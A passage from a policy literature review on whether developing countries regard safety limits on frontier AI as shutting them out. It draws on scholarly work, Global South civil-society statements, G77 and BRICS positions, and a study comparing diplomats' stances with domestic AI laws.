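3. People there could adapt a powerful open model and make it dangerous.
4. Developing countries have often shaped international rules, including those on climate and drug patents.

The paper relies on argument and historical analogy, and it assumes a danger of catastrophe. The first and third reasons imply that a safety limit could not bind only the leading companies at home. If a Californian company could avoid a licence by renting a data centre in India, the rule would have to cover India too. India might then lose business before it had a frontier developer of its own, which would give it a more concrete grievance than it has now. The need to cover India would also give it something to bargain with.

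The paper's history of climate and patent talks suggests that the story a government believes about a technology affects the rules it will accept. If so, a government that hears only about AI's benefits would have little reason to accept a delay, and people who want limits have a reason to explain the risks in these countries' own terms.

Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues later tried to do that in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (2024). They describe six dangers: economic decline, deadlier armed conflict, lasting authoritarian rule, mass manipulation, the further subordination of local cultures, and AI that doesn't act on human values, which could in the worst case cause human extinction. They argue that weak state institutions and economies built on cheap labour would make many of these harms worse. Their evidence is other people's research and expert forecasts.

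The economic danger is the most relevant to the ladder-pulling charge. Rich countries' companies have moved telemarketing and IT support to poorer countries because labour costs less there. If AI could do those jobs, the companies might bring the work home and automate it. Slower progress at the frontier would then give a call-centre worker in Manila more time to find another job, whether or not the Philippines ever built a model. The charge treats the leaders' progress as something late developers are missing out on, but this example shows how it could also harm them. Still, a government could draw the opposite lesson and hurry to build its own AI before the jobs disappeared.

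The Brookings article by Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan and its shorter academic version are more optimistic, arguing that safety helps innovation. They also rely on argument. Their examples from Costa Rica and Kenya concern ordinary digital security and trust, so they are better evidence for secure software than for a limit on frontier models.

These works agree partly because they share authors. Abungu was an author of the first two, and Adan of the first and the Brookings article. Several of the other authors worked with the ILINA Program, a Kenyan group that studies AI safety. Scholars who chose that field are more likely than most to favour safety limits, so their agreement is weak evidence of opinion in African universities generally.

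Okolo and Raji provide a useful check because they focus on inequality. Their chapter reviews laws, strategies and published research, and does not report interviews with officials. They complain that the EU's rules spread to countries with different problems and enforcement capacity, and that companies and governments in the leading countries set the standards everyone else must follow. They recommend training for officials, money for travel, and a larger part for developing countries in writing technical standards from the start. They do not ask governments to drop safety rules or say that a limit on frontier models would keep anyone out. But a standard written without developing countries could still exclude them, which is partly why Okolo and Raji want them involved early.

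### Campaigners who think the companies have too much freedom

Days before the Geneva Dialogue in July 2026, two coalitions from the Global South issued a joint statement. CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026) puts their membership at 45 and 26 civil society organisations. CIPESA (2026), an African member of the second coalition, published the full text. It has five demands:

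- an end to "AI extractivism", with AI developed under the precautionary principle, which means acting against a serious danger before the proof is complete
- "common but differentiated responsibilities" in international cooperation on AI
- a worldwide moratorium on selling and using AI that poses a high risk to human rights, and a binding treaty on the conduct of multinational companies
- rules on data that respect each country's development and communities' rights over their data
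- publicly owned computing power for researchers in developing countries, modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory

The coalitions describe the present order as neocolonial and say it grants "unbridled impunity to powerful corporations". Their complaint is roughly that the companies at the top face too few rules while poorer countries supply the minerals, water and badly paid labour. They don't treat safety limits as a form of exclusion.

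The moratorium is the strongest restriction in the statement, but its examples are remote biometric recognition, social scoring, spyware and autonomous weapons. It covers sale and use, so a company could keep training larger models under it. On the strict definition, the statement therefore does not address safety limits on frontier AI. The precautionary principle would support such limits if it were applied to frontier models, because developers would then be expected to show that a model was safe before releasing it.

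The coalitions used "common but differentiated responsibilities", a climate principle that the G77 left out of its own speeches, to ask for global commitments to pay for AI infrastructure and models in the South. The principle could instead be used to argue for lighter tests for late developers.

The Global South Alliance's *Priorities for the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) has a similar emphasis, calling for stronger accountability for large technology companies, protection for workers, and money for capacity-building. In *Governance Gaps* (2025), Brazil's Igarapé Institute called coordination and oversight from the global to the local level critical for sharing AI's benefits and reducing its harms. Sidgel wanted human rights to be the benchmark for regulating AI.

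### Who comes closer to making the charge

Governments have come a little closer than these campaigners to making the ladder-pulling charge. The closest were the BRICS leaders' warning about technical standards and Pakistan's warning about gatekeeping, but neither went further than Ravindran's essay. Scholars rarely make the charge either, and the works on frontier risk mostly argue that developing countries should want more safety.

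Governments and campaigners probably differ because they want to protect different people. A government must consider national companies and foreign investment, while a digital-rights group may distrust a company in Lagos as much as one in California. Developers in Bengaluru or Nairobi who would have to pass a test themselves may be the most likely to make the charge, but they hardly appear in this literature, so the charge's absence from it is weaker evidence than it first seems.

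Officials and outside experts also borrow each other's words. The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) calls AI "first and foremost a development issue" for the Global South, and the G77 used almost the same phrase in its speech at that meeting. Because the South Centre is a think tank that belongs to developing-country governments, the two statements shouldn't count as separate evidence.

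A report from Fudan University in Shanghai predicted that developing countries would cooperate loosely on affordable computing power, open models, data in local languages and AI for public services, but it did not list frontier safety. It also said that spillover from regulation elsewhere pressures these countries to adapt, which is a burden but much less severe than exclusion.

### Speeches abroad and rules at home

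Schwab and colleagues give the best evidence of whether diplomats' positions match policy at home. They read the laws, draft laws, guidance and strategies of twenty jurisdictions that have no frontier developer and recorded which duties each text imposed up to 30 July 2026. Nine of the twenty belong to the G77: Brazil, Chile, India, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates.

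Across the whole sample, only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law. No jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to have their models evaluated. Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the UAE were all in the sample and had no such requirement, but less than two months later all four backed mandatory testing before release at the international level.

They may still be sincere. As Schwab and colleagues explain, such a country must govern models built elsewhere "by companies it cannot license or tax". A Kenyan testing law might persuade a Californian company to leave Kenya, but probably not to change its model. A rule shared by many countries would be harder to avoid, so a government could reasonably support an international rule before passing its own.

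Other countries are drafting stricter rules at home than their international positions suggest. Nigeria's speech in September leaned against limits, yet Schwab and colleagues count Nigeria and Kenya among the places drafting the most demanding duties for AI providers. Some of these drafts come from legislators, not ministers. In December 2024, for instance, four combined AI bills passed their second reading in Nigeria's House of Representatives under the names of individual members. Brazil and Chile were missing from the launch of the call for mandatory testing, but this is poor evidence that they dislike regulating AI, since both were legislating ahead of several G7 countries. Brazil's bill would require a preliminary risk assessment before an AI system reached the market, according to Okolo and Raji.

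The requests for capacity match domestic policy much better. Schwab and colleagues note that many of these governments put much of their effort into computing power, skills, local languages and industry, and often see this work as the more urgent part of AI policy. A diplomat who spends most of a speech on those subjects is probably describing the government's real priorities.

All nine G77 members in the study had joined at least one of the advisory body's seven initiatives, and none is among the UN's least developed countries. The study therefore also leaves out the 118 states that had joined none. Some of those states have begun to write AI policies. Okolo and Raji counted about 13 African countries with an AI strategy or a draft by July 2025. In the Pacific, Fiji planned a national framework by 2027, and Papua New Guinea was still finishing one. Many other governments had no detailed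 AI policy for their diplomats to present, so the G77's shared wording may be their most detailed position.
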